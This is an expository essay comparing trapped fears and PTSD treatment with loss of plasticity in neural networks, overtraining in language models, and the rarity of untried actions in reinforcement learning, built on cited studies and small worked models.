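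Another suggestion is that people consider only a few explanations at a time and look for new ones only when those fail badly. If the woman believes that dogs attack unless something stops them, she can explain any number of peaceful dogs by assuming that something stopped them. She may therefore never consider that dogs are safe.

The objection is also weaker for beliefs about other people's motives. Someone who believes that people cannot be trusted may think a manipulator is just as likely to be kind as an honest person is. In that case she can't use kindness to tell them apart, and she can stay just as suspicious without counting anything twice, as a perfect reasoner with her assumptions would.

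Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, suggests why people can know that a spider is harmless and still shake. He proposes that part of the brain learns to predict bodily reactions such as arousal, and that its prediction can itself set off the reaction. If the idea of a spider makes someone's heart race, the prediction has come true. Nothing else in the brain supplies the correct amount of arousal for a harmless spider, so there may be no error to learn from. Byrnes thinks that such a fear can survive thousands of encounters, though carefully designed exposure may shift it.

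### How strong the colouring has to be

A small invented model shows when a fear can keep itself going. Let b be how good or bad the girl from the earlier example expects a meeting with a dog to feel. The meeting then feels like

felt outcome = r + c × b

where r is how pleasant the meeting really is, here a mild 0.2, and c is how strongly her expectation colours it. After each meeting her expectation moves halfway towards the felt outcome.

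Her expectation starts at −5, as it did after the bite. With no colouring (c = 0), five friendly meetings bring it above 0. With c at 0.2 it takes six. With c at 0.8 it takes 18, because the first meeting feels like −3.8, only a little better than she expected. As long as c is below 1, she always recovers eventually.

If c is 1.2, the first meeting feels like −5.8. That is worse than she expected, so her expectation falls to −5.4, and the next meeting feels worse still. Had she started at −0.5, the same meeting would have felt like −0.4, slightly better than expected, and after eight meetings she would have been above 0. The dividing line is −1, where a meeting feels exactly as bad as she expects. She recovers from anywhere above it and gets worse from anywhere below. (The model has no floor, so in practice her expectation would stop falling once a meeting felt as bad as anything can.)

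When c is 1.2, the dividing line is at −5r. If the meeting were worth 1.2 instead of 0.2, the line would move from −1 to −6, and she could recover from an expectation of −5. She could also begin with something she dreads less, such as a photograph, or find a way to stay calmer, which would lower c. Byrnes's account corresponds to c = 1 and r = 0, where the reaction depends only on the prediction and the expectation never changes.

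How large is c in real people? *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes an experiment in which people learned to link certain shapes with pictures of high or low temperatures. They then received equally hot stimuli after every shape, and their expectations of pain were self-reinforcing.

In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 111 people ten dots before each burst of heat on the forearm. The dots supposedly showed how painful earlier participants had found the heat, but they were random throughout. People still rated the heat as more painful when the dots indicated high pain than when they indicated low pain, and the effect shrank only modestly over three days of testing. The same happened when they rated the pain of other people in videos and the effort of rotating shapes in their heads.

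In the learning model that fitted best, the average weight of expectation on experience was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on the task. This weight corresponds roughly to c and is far below 1. The researchers point out that this influence slows the correction of a false expectation but can't prevent it. They also found that people changed their expectations more after surprises that agreed with the dots than after surprises that contradicted them, a second bias that can prevent correction.

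In another invented example, half of a woman's encounters with dogs feel like +1 and half like −1, so the average is 0. Her learning rate is 0.3 when an encounter is worse than she expected and 0.1 when it is better. Her expectation hovers around −0.5, because at that level a good encounter raises it by 0.15 (0.1 × 1.5) and a bad one lowers it by the same amount (0.3 × 0.5). Adding colouring of 0.2 lowers that level to about −0.63. More encounters with the same mix won't help her. But if every encounter went well, she would have no bad surprises to overweight, and the bias would only slow her recovery.

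These participants were not trauma patients, and brief heat on the arm is much less frightening than a reminder of an assault, so c could be higher in PTSD, but nobody has shown that it exceeds 1. The discounting seen in the experiment is enough to sustain a false belief when experience is mixed.

Some experiments on spider phobia suggest that felt distress does interfere with reducing avoidance. Siegel, Warren and colleagues (2017) describe a series in which spider-phobic people saw pictures of spiders too briefly, and too well masked, to cause much distress. Afterwards they were less afraid of a live tarantula and avoided it less, and the benefit lasted up to a year. Clearly visible pictures caused distress and left avoidance unchanged. Alexander's account predicts this, although looking at pictures is a much weaker treatment than staying near a real spider until the fear subsides.

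### Trauma as a failure to explore or to update

Two groups have tried to state these ideas precisely for PTSD. Linson, Parr and Friston (2020), in *Active inference, stressors, and psychological trauma*, simulated a mouse that hears faint sounds and sees dots on the horizon, which may come from a cat or a harmless dog. The mouse can roam, stop to look and listen, flee or freeze. They then strengthened its aversion to seeing the cat, from −6.25 to −10 on the model's scale, and ran 32 trials in each condition.

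The more averse mouse defended itself more often than the ordinary mouse, even when it had no particular reason to expect a cat. It was less likely to resume roaming when only the dog was in the distance, and it stayed frozen about four times as often when it believed a cat was approaching. It was no more likely to start out believing that a cat was near, but it cut its exploration short because it could tolerate less uncertainty about something so bad.

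The result therefore explains how evidence could be missed without overestimating the risk. But Linson and colleagues chose the two aversion values so that the mice would behave differently. They assumed that trauma creates the stronger aversion in a single overwhelming experience, and they did not simulate that experience or any recovery from it. Their simulation shows that strong aversion could produce behaviour like PTSD, but it does not show that this happens in patients.

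The other account, which Tobias Kube and colleagues published in 2020, is that the belief in danger persists because the brain doesn't update it enough. The account belongs to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and revises its predictions when they fail. In this account, the brain gives the belief in danger such a high starting probability after a life-threatening event that contrary evidence hardly lowers it.

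Haim-Nachum, Kube and colleagues (2024), in *Does disconfirmatory evidence shape safety- and danger-related beliefs of trauma-exposed individuals?*, used short stories to test whether people revise such beliefs when new evidence contradicts them. In one story, you are walking through a park at night and a stranger behind you speeds up when you do. You then learn that he is running for a bus. Other stories seemed safe at first and then turned threatening, such as one in which a friendly-looking dog bares its teeth. After each new fact, participants rated how plausible several explanations were.

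None of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up in the first analysis, which covered 221 Israelis. They then added more participants and repeated the analysis. This time, people with more PTSD symptoms changed their minds less in both kinds of story, though the relationship was only small to medium. The researchers had expected these people to be slow to accept that a danger was false but quick to accept that safety was false. Being slow in both directions looks more like general inflexibility than a specific difficulty in giving up beliefs about danger.

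An earlier experiment with firefighters fits the theory better. The firefighters looked at either neutral or traumatic pictures, then learned which doors in a game led to gains and which led to losses. When the doors switched, those who had seen traumatic pictures had particular trouble learning that a bad door had become good, and those with more PTSD symptoms had more trouble. Since the doors had nothing to do with fires, the pictures may have disturbed learning about bad outcomes in general while the firefighters were upset.

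*Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review, argues that predictive-processing theories too readily treat a strong expectation of danger as a malfunction, when the appropriate strength depends on a person's circumstances. The review also mentions that people having flashbacks usually still know where they are and what year it is. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Linson and colleagues that a combat veteran startled by a backfiring car never perceives a car at all and straightforwardly infers a gunshot. He may infer a gunshot for a moment, but if he is still shaking a second later, when he knows he is at home, his beliefs about the present can't be the whole problem.

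### Treatment as forced evidence

Exposure therapy for PTSD comes close to the forced-evidence test. The man from the bus stop would describe the attack aloud, repeatedly and in detail, and go back to the places he avoids. In randomised trials, people who receive this therapy generally improve more than people on a waiting list, so a general loss of the ability to learn can't explain most cases of PTSD. But many patients still have symptoms afterwards, and some drop out.

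Therapists can also provide stronger evidence than a run of safe evenings. The man may expect to collapse if he stands at the stop, or he may expect the panic never to end. He can test either prediction in half an hour, while testing the risk of another attack might take years.

Some of the evidence that changes these beliefs is already known to the patient. In cognitive therapy based on Ehlers and Clark's model, the patient goes back to the worst moment of the memory and connects it with what he has learned since, including that he survived. He already knew this but couldn't recall it when the memory came back, so he neither lacked the evidence nor quite refused to believe it.

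If false beliefs keep PTSD going, they should change before the symptoms do. Trials that tracked both during treatment have tended to find this order, in exposure therapy as well as in therapies that directly target the beliefs. This is good evidence that the beliefs help maintain PTSD, although an early improvement in something else, such as sleep, might have contributed to both changes.

Therapists disagree about whether patients must give up their precautions. Salkovskis, Clark and colleagues (1999), in *An experimental investigation of the role of safety-seeking behaviours*, studied people with panic disorder who feared public places. All of them spent 15 minutes in a situation they feared, but some kept up their usual precautions and others stopped them. Those who stopped saw what happened without the precautions, and they lost more of their anxiety and more of their belief in a catastrophe.

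Precautions may still be useful at the start if the alternative is staying at home, as long as the person eventually gives them up. Suppose the man thinks his alarm would prevent half of all attacks. After 40 safe evenings out with the alarm, his 90% belief in the one-in-ten risk should fall to about 54%. Without the alarm it would fall to 12%, and if he stayed at home it would remain at 90%.

Alexander goes further and doubts that people can learn anything from sudden, intense exposure, which therapists call flooding. That is probably too strong, given how quickly Baum's confined animals stopped avoiding. Judging by the small model, flooding would be risky for people whose dread is extreme and strongly influences what they feel. For everyone else, gradual steps may mainly make the treatment easier to accept.

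### Why fear can come back

A fear that has faded in treatment sometimes returns over time, in a new place or after another fright. Psychologists usually take this to mean that the person learned something new about safety without erasing what they had learned about danger, as the rats with the barrier apparently did. If the man practises at one bus stop at dusk with his therapist beside him, he may conclude only that this stop is safe at dusk in company, so he needs to practise at several stops, at different hours and alone.

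The small model allows for another kind of relapse. Someone with c at 1.2 who has improved from −0.9 to −0.5 is still close to the dividing line. One encounter that feels like −2 would take her to −1.25, and from there ordinary friendly meetings would make her worse. If c is below 1, the same fright sets her back by only a few meetings. A return of fear may also be reasonable. A second attack would give the man evidence that the risk is higher than he had come to think.

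### Recovery without treatment

Many people with PTSD get better without therapy. Beierl and colleagues cite a review in which nearly half of those who develop PTSD recover untreated in the following months. In their own London study, only 14 people reported receiving an evidence-based treatment for the trauma. Ordinary life probably supplies the evidence that changes people's beliefs about danger. For example, a man who has to catch the last bus home from work will ride it on forty evenings within two months, even if he would rather avoid it.

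But recovery probably isn't equally likely for everyone. If half of all patients recovered each year regardless of how long they had been ill, only about 3% would still have PTSD after five years. Ehlers and Clark developed their model because symptoms persist for years in a significant subgroup. Perhaps these are people whose circumstances let them keep avoiding what they fear, or who discount evidence that it is safe. They may also have had worse traumas. In the London data, assault survivors had more severe symptoms at six months than people hurt in collisions, which is consistent with that explanation.

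Fear might also persist because of memory or the body, rather than a trapped belief. A memory that any footstep can trigger would keep a person frightened even if he had an accurate view of the risk. So would a nervous system that stays on high alert. Linson and colleagues cite research in which the arousal that prepares the body to act is stronger in people with PTSD. Safe evenings might do little for either problem unless sitting through the memory or the arousal makes it fade, as exposure therapists believe.

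The danger may also be real. The London study excluded people whose assault was part of continuing domestic violence. A woman who still lives with the man who beat her may have the same racing heart, watchfulness and beliefs as the man at the bus stop, but she is responding to a present danger. If exposure happened to fall in a quiet week, she would wrongly learn that she was safe. She first needs somewhere safe to live.

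## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn from new data

A frightened person may never see the evidence that a danger has passed, or may discount it. A neural network can also fail to learn from good evidence, even when that evidence is in its training data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run by trial and error. Its program stored each movement and the result, and trained a network on samples from this store. The robot performed poorly when the researchers raised the number of training updates per movement from the usual one to nine. They then started a new network with random weights and the same settings, and gave it the failed robot's stored experience. The new robot soon ran almost as well as possible.

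The failed robot's data were therefore good enough to learn from. The new robot also added its own data, but it improved so quickly that much of what it learned must have come from the old data. In a harsher test, the researchers trained a network 100,000 times on its first 100 data points before continuing with normal training, and it had not recovered after nearly a million further steps.

Nikishin and colleagues use the term "primacy bias" for a tendency to fit the earliest experiences so closely that later learning suffers. The bias can also limit the data available to learn from, because a robot that keeps falling over collects little data about running.

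### What goes wrong inside a network

Researchers at first blamed the primacy bias on this close fit to early data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they have since turned to causes they can measure inside the network.

One cause is that some units stop responding to their inputs. A network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds a constant. In many networks, a unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 2 and a constant of −3. Its total is always between −3 and −1, so it always outputs zero. Changing the weight to 2.01 doesn't change the output, so gradient training leaves the weight at 2. The unit is stuck in much the same way as the greedy learner, because training can correct it only when its output isn't zero.

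Weights also tend to grow during training. Many modern networks rescale the numbers that pass between layers, so doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged. But a training step of a given size then has less effect, just as moving the tip of a long stick by a centimetre turns it through a smaller angle than moving the tip of a short one. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as

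effective learning rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

With plain gradient training, the effective learning rate is the learning rate setting divided by the square of the weights' size. The size is squared because doubling the weights also halves the gradient. Adam, a popular training method, evens out the size of the steps, so the setting is divided by the size itself. Doubling the weights therefore cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter with plain gradient training and to a half with Adam, even if the setting stays the same.

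A layer's units can also become too similar. A layer of 512 units can in principle represent a picture with 512 independent numbers. If one unit's output is always double another's, the two together carry no more information than either alone. When this happens throughout a layer, its outputs vary along only a few dimensions, and later layers cannot distinguish two pictures that produce the same outputs.

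Finally, engineers lower the learning rate on purpose, so that the network makes large changes early and small adjustments later. Developers of language models usually lower it to between 0 and 10% of its maximum (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*). At a hundredth of the original rate, a change that would have taken 100 steps takes about 10,000. Engineers can reverse this by raising the rate, but a unit that has stopped responding needs some kind of repair.

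### Early damage in image networks

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether blurred images early in training can do lasting harm to a network, as an untreated cataract can to a child's sight. They first trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it for 160 passes through the sharp originals. If the blur had lasted more than 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered. In the worst cases it made about three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp photographs.

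Unlike the study of children adopted from Romania, an experiment on networks can separate the effect of age from that of duration. Achille and colleagues blurred the photographs for 40 passes each time, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm about 30 passes into training, when the network would normally be improving fast. Later in training, the same amount of blur did little or no harm.

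The type of bad data also mattered. Networks that started with upside-down photographs or shuffled labels (every cat might be labelled "ship") soon recovered once the data were correct. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. According to the researchers, this is because noise contains nothing to learn, whereas blurred photographs teach the network, wrongly, that pictures have no fine detail. By their measurements, a network that had seen blurred photographs for too long relied heavily on its later layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the blur was removed.

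Early training can also harm a network when the data contain no false information. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared networks trained on half of a set of photographs and then on the whole set with networks trained on the whole set from random weights. The first method, called a warm start, would be useful to companies because new data arrive every day and retraining from scratch is expensive.

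Both kinds of network fitted the training photographs equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on new photographs. With plain gradient training, an 18-layer network reached 51.7% accuracy after a warm start and 56.2% from scratch. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. A much simpler model without hidden layers lost almost no accuracy from a warm start. Even a few passes through the first half of the training photographs lowered accuracy somewhat.

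Ash and Adams did find settings, such as higher learning rates, that removed the difference. But training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little relation to those from the first round. The network seemed to do well only when it lost what it had learned in that round. A better remedy, which they called "shrink and perturb", is to multiply every weight by a number below 1 and add a little random noise before each new round. This removed most or all of the difference in several settings while keeping some of the time saved by not starting from scratch.

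### Thousands of new tasks

In these experiments, a network had trouble with one later set of data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, examined what happens when new tasks keep coming. They trained a network to distinguish one pair of object types after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Each pair had 1,200 training photographs and 200 test photographs. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a drop in accuracy would mean the network had become worse at learning.

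On early pairs the network reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse. It therefore failed the new-task test, which indicates a reduced capacity to learn. The network had never had to tell stop signs from school buses before, so its poor performance was not due to something it had already learned about stop signs.

Dohare and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulated ant that they trained to walk using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method developers also use on language models. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor. The ant learned to walk on the first surface and then did worse and worse. Even on an unchanging floor, an ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and by 20 million steps it was failing every time. Its data kept changing because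 its own behaviour did.

As the networks declined, more of their units switched off, their weights grew and their descriptions of the input became less varied. But early damage and this gradual decline may have different causes. Deep linear networks have several layers but no units that switch off below a threshold. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that these networks do not lose plasticity. But *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that they have critical periods, which depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. Early data can therefore do lasting harm to a network even if none of its units switch off.

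### Resetting part of the network

The simplest repair is to erase part of what the network has learned. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave the last layers of their networks new random weights, and in one method replaced the whole network, but kept the stored experience. After each reset, performance fell and then recovered, often to a higher level than before. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 501 to 656 with one training method and from 569 to 762 with another, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Performance suffered badly if they also erased the stored experience. Similarly, the girl who was bitten would keep all her memories of dogs but lose her learned reaction to them, so that she could relearn how to react from everything she had seen.

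Resetting whole layers is wasteful if most of their units still work. Dohare and colleagues developed a more selective method, continual backpropagation, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. The method occasionally gives the least useful units new random input weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacements do not disturb what the network already does, and it does not reset them again until they have had time to learn. In one image experiment, it replaced about one unit in the final 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

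That experiment added new types of object five at a time. After all 100 types, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch, but the network with continual backpropagation had lost no plasticity. The ant on the unchanging floor also kept improving when its network combined this method with a slight pull on all the weights towards zero.

Dohare and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that lasting plasticity requires a random element that gradient training lacks. Pulling the weights towards zero involves no randomness, yet it kept the object-recognition network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the ant, because its network's weights became too small for it to settle on a good way of walking.

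Lyle and colleagues had success without random resets by keeping the weights from growing and temporarily raising the learning rate when new data arrived. Networks that had started on 10% or 50% of a set of photographs ended up as accurate as those trained on the full set from the start. In video games, repeatedly raising the rate sometimes made learning unstable. Raising it ten times early in training and then keeping it low was more reliable.

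### Does long training make language models rigid?

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. Long pretraining might leave the model less able to learn from these examples.

To test this, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026) repeatedly trained models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per turn. After each round of eight, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its predictions improved. They discarded the copy afterward so that Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

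At first, practice with other languages made Vietnamese easier for most of the models. Eventually it became harder again for all of them, and this happened earlier in smaller models. Across eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights (leaving out the table that represents the vocabulary), the turning point roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token turns. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the turning point by about 77%. The formula puts it at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Some developers already go further than that. Llama-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

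This does not mean that Llama-3-8B can no longer learn. The formula comes from models less than a twentieth of its size, and the turning point is only where learning Vietnamese stops getting easier. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, so differences between the training languages can hide it. But they also found it in the three models they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

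None of the usual internal causes of plasticity loss explained the results. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth round. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for twelve rounds while its learning got worse. A falling learning rate cannot be responsible either, because the rate did not decline during training.

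### Fragile models

Springer and colleagues had already reported that longer pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, scoring up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

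Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as plasticity loss, and note that it appears at about the point their formula predicts. But a model can do worse after fine-tuning either because it is too rigid to learn the new material or because it changes so readily that the new material damages what it knew before. Springer and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, it did more damage to those that had trained for longer.

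Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to the falling learning rate. Lowering the rate lets a model settle on weights where a small change in any of several directions makes its predictions much worse. They describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new things and to forget old ones, which is the reverse of plasticity loss. The lower score on following instructions is ambiguous, because a model that has forgotten general knowledge will also answer requests less well. Overtraining looks more like fragility than rigidity, so its agreement with the Vietnamese formula may be a coincidence.

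Some remedies change how developers pretrain the model. Yano and colleagues kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. Their model with 8 billion weights scored 0.8 points lower than the best comparison model before fine-tuning, but 1.1 points higher afterwards. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls the weights harder towards zero, helped models with up to 4 billion weights learn more from fine-tuning. For one model with a billion weights and a long training run, the standard strength of 0.1 gave the best predictions before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results afterwards. Developers who choose pretraining settings by how well the model predicts text may therefore choose the wrong ones for fine-tuning.

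Another approach is to favour wide valleys directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a training method designed to do this reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. It also reduced by 40% the damage from storing each weight in only four bits. All these methods prevent problems in models that developers have yet to train. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggested resetting inactive units in language models too, but did not test this.

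### Too much imitation before reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model on example solutions and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the successful ones. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that too much fine-tuning can make reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on solutions to mathematics problems, for either 2 or 32 passes. Before reinforcement learning, the two versions scored about the same on a standard test, solving 15.2% and 15.8% of problems at the first attempt. After it, the version with 32 passes had improved much less than the other.

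Liu and colleagues attribute this to lost plasticity. The longer-trained model's weights had moved much further from their original values. During reinforcement learning, its gradients were larger than the other model's, yet its weights changed less. But its next-word choices had also become nearly certain. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. Reinforcement learning compares different solutions, so a model that almost always writes the same one may have too little evidence to learn from. Training both versions on correct solutions from another source would help separate the two explanations.

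The remedy does not separate them either. The researchers averaged the overtrained model's weights with those of the model before fine-tuning, then reset the units most responsible for its overconfidence. The repaired model again improved under reinforcement learning, but its confidence in its answers was also lower before that training began.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning itself damages a language model's ability to learn. It might, since PPO ruined the ant's learning even when the floor stayed the same. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a different problem: reinforcement learning reduced the range of problems language models could solve, mainly because practice on some problems interfered with others and favoured those the model could already solve before training. A model could lose solutions this way and still be able to relearn them from good examples.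 To find out whether it can still learn, researchers would have to give a model many rounds of reinforcement learning and test how well it learns something new after each one, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese.

### Networks that forget too easily

Neural networks have long had a reputation for changing too much. A network that learns one task and then another often loses its skill at the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with a billion weights each, and all four lost some of their general ability. Models trained with smaller steps lost less, even when they fit the new examples equally well.

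A network can suffer from forgetting and plasticity loss at the same time. New training can erase its old skills without teaching it the new ones well, much as a man of eighty may have forgotten his school French and still find Spanish hard to learn.

But forgetting makes a reduced capacity to learn a less likely explanation for why a language model keeps a bad habit. If a modest amount of fine-tuning can damage skills that took trillions of tokens to learn, it can probably also change a habit, as long as the training examples show the better behaviour. The measured losses of plasticity in language models are small and appear after very long training. If an ordinary model keeps a bad habit, it's more likely that it hasn't been trained on enough of the right examples.

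### Is childhood like a high learning rate?

In *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares childhood to the early part of a training run. He imagines searching for the summit of Everest, where jumping 500 miles at a time helps you find the Himalayas at first, but the same jump near the summit would land you in New Delhi. Children may also make larger updates than adults, so one bad experience can leave them with a trapped prior, a belief they can't shift later. His example is a cousin who bit into a cherry tomato as a small child, was upset when it burst in his mouth, and still hates tomatoes in his thirties.

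The updating rule supports part of this. Suppose the burst tomato scores the same as the dog bite, and a good tomato the same as a friendly dog. At a learning rate of 0.5, the boy's estimate also drops to −5. If his rate then falls to 0.05, he needs 35 good tomatoes to bring his estimate above zero. An adult with a rate of 0.05 would drop only to −0.5 after the same burst tomato, and would need eight good ones.

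But a high learning rate also helps a child recover. If the boy had gone on eating tomatoes while his rate was still 0.5, he would have needed only three good ones to recover. So the falling rate traps him only if he avoids tomatoes until it has fallen, or if his dread spoils the taste of each new one, as Alexander's idea of a trapped prior implies. Sensitive periods in children may also have causes unrelated to the size of updates.

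The network experiments only partly fit the comparison. Achille and colleagues still found a critical period when they kept the learning rate constant, though it lasted longer. So early experience can do lasting harm even when the rate does not fall. But their constant rate was only a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, and a higher one might have let the network recover.

Engineers can raise the learning rate whenever they like, since they set the schedule. That may not be enough if the network's weights have grown, so Lyle and colleagues also controlled the size of the weights. Developers of language models can likewise use a higher rate in fine-tuning than the one that ended pretraining. But when Yano and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning rate separately for each model, the models whose rate had fallen during pretraining still did worse, likely because they had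 settled into a narrower valley in the loss landscape. Alexander's account of childhood has no obvious counterpart to this narrowing.

Alexander doubts that the learning rate explains everything. As a child he once thought he was about to drown at a beach, which sounds worse than having a tomato burst, yet he now likes beaches as much as anyone. He also mentions animals that cannot see out of one eye for the first few months of life and never learn to use it properly. They are much more like the networks that started with blurred photographs, because in both cases poor early input disrupts the basic processing of images. The tomato is more like a wrong label on a clear picture, and the networks that started with shuffled labels soon recovered once they were given the right ones.

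## Actions that language models almost never try during reinforcement learning

A language model can usually change a habit if its training examples show the better behaviour, but in reinforcement learning nobody supplies those examples. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is called on-policy training because the model learns only from answers it has just written itself. If it never writes a certain kind of answer, no score can show whether that kind would have worked.

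Developers use this method mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer or run the code. In each round, the model typically makes 8 or 16 attempts at each problem.

### How rarity slows learning

Suppose a model can approach a set of geometry problems in two ways. Working out coordinates always fails and scores 0. Adding a line to the diagram always works and scores 1. The model adds a line with probability p, which depends on a preference z that researchers call a logit:

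p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A preference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −2.2 gives 10% and −6.9 gives 0.1%.

Gradient training changes z in proportion to how much a small rise in z would improve the average score. A small rise in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising p improves the average score in proportion to Δ, the difference between the two scores. With a learning rate of η, the average change in z per update is therefore

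η × p(1 − p) × Δ

The factor p is there because the model has to produce an action before it can learn from it. Training raises z by η(1 − p) when the model adds a line, and leaves z unchanged when it uses coordinates, which scores 0. The model adds a line only a fraction p of the time, so the average increase in z is p times η(1 − p). *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for any number of actions, in which each action's preference changes by η times its probability times its advantage, meaning how much better than average it scores.

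With η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, a model that starts at p = 10% needs about 133 average updates to reach 50%. One that starts at 0.1% needs about 10,100, roughly half of them to reach 0.2%.

Those figures assume that every update changes z by the average amount. In practice, the model learns from a limited batch of attempts. If each batch has 64 attempts and p is 0.1%, the model will add a line at least once in only about 6% of batches. In the other 94%, every attempt scores 0 and z doesn't change.

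A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) partly compensates for this. It scores a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. A single success among 64 attempts then counts about eight times as much as it would without the division. But if every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. This is most likely to happen on the problems that the model most needs to learn from.

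Unlike the greedy learner, which abandons an option after bad results, this learner always has some chance of adding a line, so it will eventually recover with enough attempts. The formula isn't biased against the rare action either. If adding a line scored 1 less than using coordinates, the same training would need about 10,100 updates to reduce its probability from 50% to 0.1%. Learning is slow in both directions when the probability is tiny, so a very rare action has usually become rare through a great deal of earlier training.

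### Supplying the missing examples

Suppose the model instead trains on a teacher's written solutions that add a line. Each update then raises z by η(1 − p), without the factor of p, because the model no longer has to choose the action itself. Starting from 0.1%, the probability of adding a line reaches 50% after about 79 updates instead of 10,100. Starting from 10%, it takes about 31 instead of 133, so supplied examples help most when the action is rare.

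In this example, a success has the same effect on z whether the model finds it or a teacher supplies it. The only difference is how often each kind occurs. So whether the model stays stuck depends more on the source of the data than on gradient training itself.

The two-action example simplifies real training, in which an answer contains hundreds or thousands of tokens and the model uses the same weights for every problem. Because the weights are shared, practice on one problem can make a rare approach more common on another. Supplying examples of a better action requires someone who knows what that action is.

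### Models become more certain as they train

Reinforcement learning can also make fairly common actions rare. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming. They tracked entropy, which falls to zero as a model becomes certain of its next token. Without countermeasures, entropy fell sharply at the start of training and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

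Cui and colleagues found that they could predict accuracy from entropy with the formula

accuracy = b − a × e^H

where H is the entropy and a and b depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out. For one family of models, they fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

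One explanation for the fall in entropy is that rewarding an already common action makes the model more certain, while rewarding a rare one makes it less certain. The model mostly samples common actions, and early in training these tend to be the ones that score well, so rewards mostly make it more certain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the fall mainly to tokens in answers that scored above average.

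The dogs and bees in the experiments stopped trying an option after it had hurt them. A language model can stop trying an approach that has never gone badly, because training makes another, successful approach more likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, this leaves less for the other approaches.

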